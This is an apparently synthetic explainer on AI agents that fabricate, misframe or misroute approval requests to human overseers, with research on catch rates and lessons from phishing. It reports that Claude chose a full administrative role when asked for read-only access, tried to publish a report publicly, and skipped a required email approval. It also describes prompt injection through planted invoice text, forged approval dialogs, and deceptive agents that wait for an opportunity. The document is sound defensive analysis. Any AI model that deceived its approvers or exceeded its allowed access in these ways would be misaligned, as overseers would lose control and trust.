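# Spoofed approval requests between AI agents and their human overseers

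## How approval requests work and how they can mislead

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to do things like run commands, edit files, send email or make payments. Because a model can make bad choices, many products make the agent stop and get approval before certain actions. The approver is usually the person who set the task, but can also be a colleague or another program. An approval request is the message that asks the approver to allow or refuse one specific action.

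Approval requests protect people only as far as the requests are honest. An agent influenced by an outsider, or one with aims that nobody gave it, can invent the grounds for a request, describe the action falsely, or send the request to someone who will not check it closely. The approver then consents to something they have not understood, and the log still records that a human approved it.

### From tool call to execution

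Suppose a bakery uses an agent to pay its bills, and the owner tells it to pay this month's invoices. The agent reads the invoices and issues a tool call, which is the exact instruction to a tool with all its arguments. In this case, the call specifies the payment tool, a payee, an account number and £640. The call is only text the model has produced, so no money moves until a separate program carries it out.

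That program checks its rules before asking a person. According to the developer documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, the program checks the rules that forbid calls, then the session's permission mode, then the rules that allow calls. Only a call that none of these has settled goes to a person. Execution stops until the person answers, and the application around the agent receives the tool's name and arguments to display. OpenAI's equivalent software works in much the same way. A developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels a customer's order, as needing approval. The model can still decide to use the tool, but the run halts until somebody approves or rejects the call.

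The approver reads the request on an approval card, which may be a dialog box, a line in a terminal or a message on a phone. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that some cards show only "allow this action?", some print the literal command, and some display every changed line of a file. Cards most commonly show the literal command on a single line. Fuller displays mostly accompany rarer decisions, such as approving a whole plan.

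The approver then answers, at minimum with a yes or no. After a plain yes, the program runs the tool with the arguments in the tool call. Anthropic's documentation also describes letting the approver change the arguments before agreeing, or refuse and give a reason that the agent then reads. An approver can also agree and have the program remember the approval, so that matching calls skip the card next time. This kind of approval, which also covers later actions of a stated type, is called a standing grant.

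The agent controls the tool call, the approver controls the answer, and the program controls execution. Developers and users normally control whether the agent has to ask at all, but sometimes the agent has a say too. Wang and colleagues describe a setting in Microsoft's Agent Framework under which the agent escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold.

It is less clear who controls the card. Some products print the raw command, as Claude Code does by default according to Wang and colleagues, so Weng (2026) is too sweeping in arguing, in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, that the user approves a summary the agent wrote. But the agent also writes the command, and few non-programmers can read one. Most people will rely on any plain-language description beside it, and if the agent wrote that description, they are taking the agent's word. Security researchers have already shown that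 a compromised agent can forge the approval dialogs of deployed products.

An approval request is also different from an ordinary question. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether models ask at the right times by making them choose between acting, asking for authorization, requesting missing information and refusing. When Claude asks a clarifying question through Anthropic's software, it writes the question and the suggested answers, and the reply goes back to Claude as information. If the bakery's agent asks in the chat whether to make a payment and the owner says "no", the agent receives that answer only as advice, whereas a "no" on the approval card stops the payment. People encounter both kinds of request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to get approval or confirmation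 11% of the time.

### How many products ask

Approval steps are now common. Wang and colleagues found them in 15 of the 21 products they examined, based on public documentation up to April 2026. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and four of them asked the user for permission at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. It had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, although ordinary ChatGPT needed permission to do so. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, report, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the same product asks before sensitive steps such as a checkout, so the two accounts may concern different actions.

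The Index covers 30 general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025 and shows that approval requests are less consistent than the count of 15 in 21 suggests. Command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands. Browser agents tend to ask only at steps such as logging in or paying, and one of them, Perplexity's Comet, had no such approval requests. Several business platforms run their agents on triggers, such as the arrival of an email, with nobody involved while the task runs. Both surveys rely on what companies publish, and Wang and colleagues' sample leans towards coding tools, where asking is most common.

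Newer systems often mix the approaches. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing with three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent only proposes changes, and at the highest, it acts without confirmation. At the default middle level, it works freely inside the user's own project but needs approval for riskier writes and for every workflow it submits. Workflow submissions need approval even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

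An approval step doesn't guarantee that a person reviews each action. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls made through its public interface had a human in the loop in some way, based on Claude's classification of the calls. But it also found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. In August, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The reviewer is a model that allows or blocks actions in the person's place. After a block, the agent looks for another route or asks the user directly. People therefore see fewer approval requests, but those they do see are more likely to involve something risky, so it matters more that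 each one is accurate.

### How an agent comes to mislead

A compromised agent is one that an outsider steers, usually through prompt injection. A language model reads its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, a confusion that Michael and Roesner call unavoidable. If an invoice in the bakery's inbox contains a sentence addressed to any AI that reads it, the agent may treat that sentence as part of its job. The outsider only has to place text where the agent will find it, such as in an email, a web page or a shared document. Users can also make the attack easier without meaning to. Wang and colleagues describe someone who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which authorises whatever instructions the file contains.

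This happens to real products. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they cover. The documented incidents are concentrated in browser agents. In 2025, researchers found that the content of a malicious page could reach Comet's agent as commands.

How often such attacks work now depends heavily on the model. In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each, in a comparison that Anthropic paid for and published. Without added safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average against Anthropic's latest models and in 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automated reviewer switched on, none succeeded against the Claude models and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had tuned the attacks to an older Claude model, not to any of the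 models they measured, and an attacker who tunes to the actual target would presumably do better.

A misaligned agent can mislead its overseers without any outsider's involvement. It pursues aims that they did not set, perhaps because training rewarded something slightly different from what its makers intended. Milder overreach is easier to document. Anthropic reports that Claude, asked inside the company to provide read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control of the account. In another case, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked both actions. Neither case looks like deceit. But if a person had been asked to approve the first action on a card that read "set up billing access", the card would have misled them regardless of Claude's intent.

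Much the same defence can therefore work against both sorts of agent. Weng assumes that the adversary controls the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, its summaries and everything it writes to the screen, and that only certain programs outside the agent can be trusted. A card designed on that assumption never relies on anything the agent says, so it works whether the trouble began with a planted sentence, a tampered tool or a model with a hidden flaw from training.

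Some defenses against outside attackers do not work against a misaligned agent. A filter that scans incoming documents for planted instructions won't stop an agent that is pursuing its own aims. A misaligned agent might also behave well for months while it waits for an opportunity, which an instruction planted in an invoice can hardly do. Researchers have mostly focused on outside attackers. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, six have no stated threat model, and all but one are designed on the assumption that the agent and the company providing it mean well.

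### Fabricated, misframed and misrouted requests

A fabricated request has an invented origin, urgency or supporting facts. For example, the bakery's agent asks to pay the flour supplier today, saying the supplier has threatened to stop deliveries when it has not. Even so, the payee and the sum on the card may be correct.

A misframed request concerns a real action but describes it falsely or leaves out an important detail. For example, the approval card might read "pay flour invoice, £640" when the tool call sets up a monthly payment of £640.

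A misrouted request may be entirely accurate, but it goes to the wrong approver, or arrives at a time or in a form that avoids scrutiny. For example, an agent might send a request for an unusually large payment to the Saturday assistant, who can approve it but has never seen the accounts. The agent might also time a request to reach the owner as the fortieth of the afternoon.

One request can be all of these at once, but it helps to separate the kinds, mainly because they call for different checks. Comparing the card with the tool call exposes the monthly payment, but it can't show that the supplier's threat is imaginary. Somebody has to check that against a source other than the agent.

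An honest mistake can put the same wrong words on an approval card, but it needs different remedies. The agent may misunderstand its own command, or the product may be at fault, as in a case that Michael and Roesner found in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. The warning on a card asking to delete files in a folder suggested that the permission would end when a new task began, but the old task kept the permission and could use it again when the user reopened it. The approver is misled whether or not anyone intended it, and an accurate card would help in both cases, but a mistake does not adapt to the checks around it.

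An agent can act without sending any approval request, true or false. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to require approval for email drafts, but it created one anyway, with a note in the browser's log that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. Improving the approval card would not have helped, because the gate that should have required approval failed and no card appeared.

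In the remaining case, the request is truthful, but the approval process still fails because a person unwisely approves it. In an experiment by Anthropic, most of the paid testers allowed a plainly dangerous command that was in full view on the card.

### What an approver must be able to rely on

An approval is meaningful only if the approver can trust that the request is genuine, that it shows what will happen, that it has reached the right person, and that the answer covers only this action. Weng gives a similar list for coding agents, with two conditions on the content of the request, one on the channel that carries it, and one on what may run afterwards. That list leaves out the choice of approver, which matters little for a developer working alone but a great deal in a firm where several people can approve requests.

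A genuine request comes from the program that guards the action, over a connection that the agent can neither imitate nor answer, and the circumstances it cites are real. A secure connection establishes only where the request came from, so an authentic card could still cite false circumstances, such as the flour supplier's threat.

To show what will happen, the card must reflect the tool call itself. A trusted renderer, a program outside the agent's control, does this by building the card from the call. Weng promises only that the card will be accurate, and a person can still misread it.

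An approval request should reach someone who has the authority to decide and enough knowledge to judge, at a time when they can give it some attention. If the agent chooses the recipient or the timing, the approver cannot assume that any of these conditions are met.

The last requirement is that, after the person answers, the program ties the approval to the exact tool call. Otherwise, a different action can run under it. Standing grants deliberately loosen this tie, and Wang and colleagues found that an option to remember the answer is the most common addition to a plain yes or no. OpenAI's developer software offers an "always approve" answer that covers one tool for the rest of a run, even if the developer saves the paused run and resumes it later. If the bakery's owner gives that answer for the payment tool, every later payment in the run goes through without an approval card, regardless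 of the amount or payee.

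## How often people catch a harmful request

An accurate approval card that reaches the right person is still useless if that person approves everything. Protection therefore also depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that an approver refuses. The catch rate means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses, because someone who refuses every request has a perfect catch rate but prevents the agent from doing any work.

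### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support making an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They answered an agent's approval requests while working in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study.

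Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused a dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a sampling error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

This test was easy in one respect, because the dangerous command was in plain view, with no false description or invented emergency. A misframed request gives the approver less reliable information, so the catch rate would probably be even lower under the same conditions.

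The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work because they had no code of their own to lose. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Some interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent runs in a controlled environment, and 30.8% of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions said they take more care at work than on personal projects. A developer working on a live system might therefore do better than 13.6%, though there is no figure for how much better.

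The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the late group or whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the faster clickers, which would explain part of the fall. Anthropic also gives no false refusal rate for the testers.

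The study shows how people typically answer prompts, not how well a careful person can answer them. Anthropic's engineers accepted this distinction in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They wrote that switching to the automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

People have done much better in other experiments. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day of email and travel errands. Cards described the actions in plain language, and seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants refused 142 of these 238 requests, about 60%, and still approved 94% of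 the actions that the errands required. Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. In a study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people shown a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests.

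The most likely reason for the gap is that harmful requests were more common in some studies than in others. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and more than a third in Yan's, and participants in both had little to do except judge requests. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones while they were coding. That setup is much closer to how people use agents, so its 13.6% is the better starting point for anyone planning to rely on routine approvals.

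### What approval rates in everyday use can show

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Earlier in the year it had put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. It may well be right, but the rate alone isn't proof.

Suppose a share *h* of all requests is harmful, the catch rate is *c* and the false refusal rate is *f*. People then refuse a share *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f* of all requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the first term can't exceed 0.1%, however careful the approver is. Nearly all of the observed 3% would then be refusals of harmless actions, perhaps because people wanted the work done another way. A perfectly attentive user and one who never reads the card could therefore both have an approval rate of 97%.

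Asking people about their habits doesn't show how often they catch harmful requests either. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the authors suspect the last one is too low.

Users respond differently to plans, which a coding agent can present for approval before it starts work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of them. Anthropic explains the difference only by saying that people scrutinise plans more, but the difference has several plausible explanations.

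A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the intended results in ordinary sentences, while a command shows only the instruction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a project's setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this appeared in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses.

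Users also review plans at a better moment, when they have just described the task and still have it in mind. Rejecting a plan means rewriting it, whereas rejecting a command may stall half-finished work. More also depends on the decision, since Wang and colleagues note that approving a plan can replace a series of step-by-step prompts. People seem to pay more attention when the stakes are higher. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others.

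But many rejected plans probably had nothing harmful in them. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or does more than they wanted. Anthropic does not separate these cases from rejections for safety reasons, so neither the 39% nor the 3% figure measures how often people catch harmful requests.

Another problem with relying on plans is that the agent writes them, so the extra scrutiny goes to the agent's description of its work, before there are any tool calls to compare it with. Reviewing the plan is a good way to catch an honest misunderstanding, but a deceptive agent could present a sensible plan, have it approved and then do something else. According to Wang and colleagues, the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the proposed code changes, so the user can also inspect the actual work.

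### Noticing that an agent is compromised

Anthropic's testers had to spot a dangerous command, while Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied whether people notice that the agent helping them has been turned against them. The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 people online. With an agent's help, each person completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, scoring a depression questionnaire or answering email.

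The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. The hiring agent favoured a candidate whose CV contained hidden instructions. The travel agent added $10 to the fare of one company's competitor. The email agent sent personal information to an outsider and then deleted the evidence. In trial runs with GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant faced an agent that misbehaved. Current models resist such attacks far better, but the study is about what people notice once an attack has succeeded.

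Li and colleagues gave participants one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a single notice at the start, and others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every response from the agent. The rest saw a dialog box when the agent's output was suspicious and had to acknowledge it before going on. The researchers then asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The rates were 8.6% with the single notice, 20.0% with the repeated reminder and 25.0% with the dialog box. Fewer participants could describe what had gone wrong (2.7% with the single notice and 17.2% with the dialog box).

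These percentages seem to be shares of completed tasks, at three per person: 47 of 549, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but 8.6% of the 183 people listed under the static notice is not a whole number. The breakdowns by expertise also fit shares of tasks. Counted by person, the rate is a little higher, since 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, noticed at least one of the attacks they faced.

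A more serious discrepancy is that random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people according to the paper's description of its method, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. It is unclear how the second set of sizes came about, and without random assignment, readers can't confidently attribute the difference in noticing to the warnings. With the group sizes in the results, the gap between the static notice and the other two warnings is too big to be due to chance, but the gap between 20.0% and 25.0% could be.

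Li and colleagues recorded whether people said they had noticed something odd, not whether they refused anything, so none of these figures is a catch rate. Someone can find an output odd and still carry on. Every task also contained an attack, so we can't tell how often people would have reported something odd about an honest agent. This matters most for the alert, because a box announcing suspicious output may lead people to answer "yes" when they have spotted nothing themselves. The 17.2% who could describe the problem is therefore the safer figure.

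Some of the rates may be too high. In the questionnaire for one task, the researchers revealed the manipulation so that participants could rate how serious it was. Anyone who learned of it before starting the next task would have been on their guard.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. For cover letters, where the sign of tampering was an odd spelling, the rate of noticing rose from 6.3% with the static notice to 40% with the alert. For web searches it rose from 9.8% to 50%, but for travel booking only from 7.9% to 15%, and for email from 9.3% to 15%. Each alert figure is rough because it comes from about 20 completed tasks, but the pattern makes sense, since people who are interrupted have a reason to look but still need something they can check.

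Knowing that a task was dangerous did not help people much in noticing an attack. Participants rated the medical scenario the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed the attack in it only 7.3% of the time. People who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the attack often trusted AI agents more afterward, and some said the alerts had made them feel safer.

### Whether experts do better

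Li and colleagues found that participants with advanced technical or coding expertise noticed problems slightly less often than other participants under all three warnings: 6.8% against 9.6% with the static notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of the others.

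Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output, which they are good at judging, and assume that the agent is working properly. Experts may also assume that an agent that performs well must be secure. These explanations are interpretations of participants' comments, and the experiment did not test them. The paper also reports no significance test for the gap. Pooled across the three warnings, the figures are 44 of 357 tasks for experts and 84 of 552 for the others, a difference of three percentage points that could easily be chance. The data support the claim that technical expertise brought no visible advantage, but not that it made people worse.

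Expertise seemed to help in an experiment where the fault was in the work itself. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent that sometimes delivered code that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

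The two results are compatible if skill helps people judge a piece of work but does little to make them ask whether someone has tampered with the agent that made it. A senior engineer would then be a good choice to review a risky database command, but no better than anyone else at noticing that the reason given for it is false.

Confidence was a poor indicator of whether people had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

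### Several harmful requests in a row

An agent attempting harm may not need every request to succeed. Suppose it sends three harmful requests to a developer who has a 13.6% chance of refusing each one, independently of the others. The chance that the developer refuses all three is 0.136³, or about 0.25%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 99.7%.

| Point in the session | Catch rate | At least one of three passes | All three pass |
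|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 99.5% | 57.2% |
| Average over the study | 13.6% | 99.7% | 64.5% |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 99.99% | 85.7% |

At least one harmful request is almost certain to get through from the start of a session, so that chance hardly changes later. But the chance that the developer refuses at least one falls from 35.5% at the average catch rate to 14.3% late in a session. This drop matters because even one refusal could lead someone to look into what the agent is doing.

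It is convenient to assume that each harmful request gives a person an independent chance to notice, but this is probably false. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the study didn't measure how the same person would answer a second. In HAT-Lab, noticing was concentrated in certain people. If each task had been an independent chance to notice, about 107 participants would have noticed at least one attack, but only 85 did. Alertness can also carry over from one task to the next. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

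The main result holds without the assumption. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the best case for the defender is that the developer is alert for either all three requests or none of them. Even then, at least one request passes 86.4% of the time, or 95% late in a session. The chance of any refusal is only 13.6%, or 5% late in a session, so a refusal is less likely to give the agent away when catches cluster this way.

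Again assuming independence, an approver would need to catch about 98.3% of harmful requests to keep the chance of missing at least one of three below 5%. At the 60% catch rate of Yan's participants, that chance would be 78%.

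## What phishing research says about false requests

Phishing uses messages or websites that impersonate someone trustworthy to get people to hand over a password, open a harmful file or send money. The target is in much the same position as an approver facing a false request, because both must decide whether to comply based on what is on a screen. Researchers have studied phishing for two decades, often with thousands of participants. Their findings on what people overlook apply well to agents, but much of the usual advice on spotting fakes does not.

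### Missing signs of authenticity

Browsers have long displayed signs that help people recognise a genuine site, such as its address and a padlock for an encrypted connection. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, tested whether people use these signs. They showed 22 university students and staff 7 genuine websites and 12 fakes, and asked which were genuine. Participants judged an average of 11.6 of the 19 correctly, compared with the 9.5 expected from guessing. The most convincing fake was a copy of a bank's home page, at an address with two v's in place of a w. It fooled 20 of the 22, including a customer of the bank who had expert security knowledge.

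The five participants who looked only at a page's content had the five lowest scores. Others checked the browser's own security indicators but gave more weight to a padlock inside the page, where anyone can put one. Two trusted a fake bank page partly because they thought its animated bear would be hard to copy. Appearance also misled people about a genuine page from the broker E*Trade, which 17 of the 22 participants rejected. The page had a plain design and an address belonging to another company.

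An attacker can also copy the browser's security indicators. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) built web pages that displayed a fake browser window inside the real one, with its own address bar and padlock. An agent that displays an imitation approval card in its chat window is doing something similar. Of 27 people who knew they were looking for fakes, 63% judged the fake windows genuine. Windows in the wrong colour scheme fooled people just as often, and most participants struggled to see the mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Only three people rejected all three fake windows. Two of them had tried a browser function that the imitation lacked, and the third distrusted every pop-up.

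Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, went further by testing some people with their own money at stake. Some banks at the time had each customer choose a picture that the site displayed at every login, and told customers not to enter their password if the picture was missing. The researchers asked 67 customers of one bank to carry out routine tasks online, some with their own accounts and some as an invented customer, and made each login look more suspicious than the last.

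| Change to the login page | Entered the password anyway | Of those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of an encrypted connection | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Customer's picture missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page browser warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The researchers replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, and the notice misspelled "maintenance". The result therefore doesn't show how many people overlooked the missing picture and how many noticed but accepted the explanation. This difference hardly matters for an approval process, because an agent that can leave out a security sign can usually also give a reason for its absence.

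These studies were small and their browsers are outdated, so their percentages don't predict how people will treat a modern approval card. An artificial setting can also make people careless, and participants in Schechter and colleagues' experiment took more care with their own accounts than with invented ones. But a later experiment, *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, found that neither higher pay nor prompting people to think about security changed how well the images worked. And in the other two studies, participants were looking for fakes, which should have made them better at spotting them than they would be in daily life.

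People most likely overlook a missing security sign because they have to remember, in the middle of another task, that it should be there. A warning appears on the screen, which gives them something to react to. Jackson and colleagues found that people fell for lookalike addresses 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time with one. The comparison is rough because the pages with warnings imitated PayPal, while the others imitated a bank that none of the participants had heard of.

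Participants who had read the browser's help file, which described its phishing warnings, were more likely to accept both real and fake sites when no warning appeared. Several had concluded that every fake would trigger a warning. The evidence is weak because the study had only 27 participants, divided into three groups. Still, designers of approval cards should take seriously the possibility that if a card flags some requests as suspicious, people will assume someone has checked the rest.

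### Whether training helps

Many organisations train their staff to resist phishing, usually by sending them simulated phishing emails and showing a training page to anyone who clicks the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial of this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Each employee received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, an error page.

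Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The choice of email made a far bigger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about a suspended email account and 30.8% clicking on one about vacation policy. About 31% clicked on the vacation email whether or not they had been trained.

The effect was small partly because few people read the training. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The odds of later clicking were about 19% lower for employees who had completed an interactive session than for those who had left theirs unfinished. Those who finished may already have been more conscientious, but completing a static page brought no such benefit, which is some evidence that the exercises themselves helped.

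Passing one test was also a weak predictor of passing the next. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a newer trial that randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training before a simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting. But the untrained group had only 462 people. If about 10% of them clicked, the margin of error for that group alone is almost three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at the hospital. The trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one, so the paper's title claims more than the data support.

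Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable recent result for training in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees of a European group of companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before going back to work. Successful attacks halved within six months. Making the course compulsory addresses the problem of people closing the training page, but the rule applied to everyone, so there was no untrained comparison group. The emails' success rates ranged from zero to 36%, and a run of weaker emails could have produced some of the fall. Ho and colleagues raise this objection to earlier studies without control groups. They also found that employees who had recently finished their compulsory annual course clicked as often as those who had finished it longer ago.

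Training of this kind might even do some harm. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees who received simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking on one email and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people. The increase largely disappeared when the page used emotional framing or urged people to report suspicious messages. This was not a randomised trial, and because the page always followed the click, the records can't separate the effect of the click from that of the page.

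Approvers might learn more from being deceived by an agent in a safe setting than from a web page. Li and colleagues report that over 90% of the HAT-Lab participants who perceived a risk said they had become more cautious. This is only stated intent, and phishing research gives good reason to wait for evidence of changed behaviour. A firm can reasonably teach approvers how its approval process works, but it shouldn't count on this to help them catch many more false requests.

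### Requests that fit the person's work

The other studies also found a gap between emails, like the large one at the hospital. Rozema and Davis graded their emails with the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST. It rates a message as harder to detect if it has few visible flaws and fits the recipient's normal work. People clicked on 7.0% of the emails that were easy to detect and 15.0% of the hard ones.

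Phishing emails that looked routine often worked better than alarming ones. The most successful email in Tóth and colleagues' study looked like a notification from Jira, a tool for tracking work, and mentioned the recipient by name. It succeeded 36% of the time, though only two of the 30 groups received it. An alert that the recipient's information had appeared on the dark web, also sent to two groups, fooled nobody. An approver who watches mainly for urgent or threatening requests would therefore miss some of the most effective false ones.

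The apparent sender also matters. Dhamija and colleagues describe an early experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which 72% of students responded to a phishing email that seemed to come from a friend, compared with 16% when the email came from an unknown address.

Language models have greatly reduced the time an attacker needs to tailor a message to one person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a tool that gathered public information about each target, wrote and sent a personalised email, and assessed whether the approach had worked. The researchers tested it on 101 people recruited for the study.

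Such attacks are hard to measure ethically under natural conditions, so for *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers asked people for their impressions instead of sending the emails to unsuspecting targets. One group read three AI-written emails and another read three real phishing emails from an industry archive. Each group also read two harmless messages. These ratings can show whether AI-written messages look less suspicious than ordinary phishing, but not how many people would act on them in a busy inbox.

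An agent that misleads its user doesn't need to search for public information about them, because it knows what they are working on and may already have their inbox and files. It also writes without spelling mistakes. Nearly all its requests would rate as hard to detect on the Phish Scale.

The click rates in these studies don't show how many people recognised the emails as fake, because some people who didn't click never opened the message. In the campaigns where Hydari and colleagues could see whether people had opened the message, only 35% had, and across all campaigns people reported 5.6% of messages as suspicious. Many employees are safe from a given phishing email because they never read it. An approver doesn't have this protection, because the agent's work stops until they answer.

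### How a deceptive agent differs from a phisher

Li and colleagues argue that someone who receives an unexpected email asks whether it is safe, while someone who has delegated a task to an agent mostly asks whether it is finished. Their explanation is plausible, and Jagatic's result with forged emails from friends is consistent with it. But HAT-Lab had no comparison group that received ordinary phishing, so it can't show how much delegation reduces people's caution.

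The usual advice against phishing is to distrust unexpected messages, check the sender, look for mistakes and, if in doubt, contact the supposed sender some other way. Suppose the bakery's agent asks to pay the flour supplier using a new account number. The request passes the first three checks, because the owner told the agent to pay the invoices and expected payment requests, the agent really did send this one, and it appears in the usual window without errors. Asking the agent whether the new number is right doesn't help, since the answer comes from the same source as the request. The owner can adapt the last piece of advice by phoning the supplier instead, using a phone number that did not come from the agent or the invoice.

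A phisher who writes to a whole company also runs the risk that an alert employee will report the email, giving security staff a chance to protect the others. Rozema and Davis compared the timing of clicks and reports for each email within each training group. In 36–55% of these combinations, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. An agent usually doesn't run this risk, because an approval request normally goes to only one person.

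In other respects, defenders are better placed against an agent than against a phisher. A bank can't control what a stranger's website displays, and no program on the victim's side can check what the stranger will do with a password. With an agent, a program outside the model receives the exact tool call before it runs, and the product's maker can decide what the approver sees. Imitation can also gain an attacker much less. While a stolen password works wherever the thief types it, a click on a fake approval card does nothing unless the program that controls the action accepts it as an approval.

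### Design rules for approval requests

The first rule from this research is that safety should not depend on a person noticing that something is missing. A special border or personal picture on genuine approval cards would be the same kind of safeguard the banks tried, and an agent could explain away its absence just as easily. Such a mark may do no harm as an extra, but the process should still be safe when the approver doesn't notice that it is missing. The program should refuse to act unless it has received a valid approval.

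An agent should also gain as little as possible from imitating an approval request. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations may get more from technical measures than from training, and give the example of password managers that fill in a password only at the correct address. The software compares addresses exactly, so it will not fill in the password at an address with two v's in place of a w. Passkeys work similarly, replacing the password with a cryptographic key tied to the genuine site. An approval process can likewise accept answers only from the genuine card.

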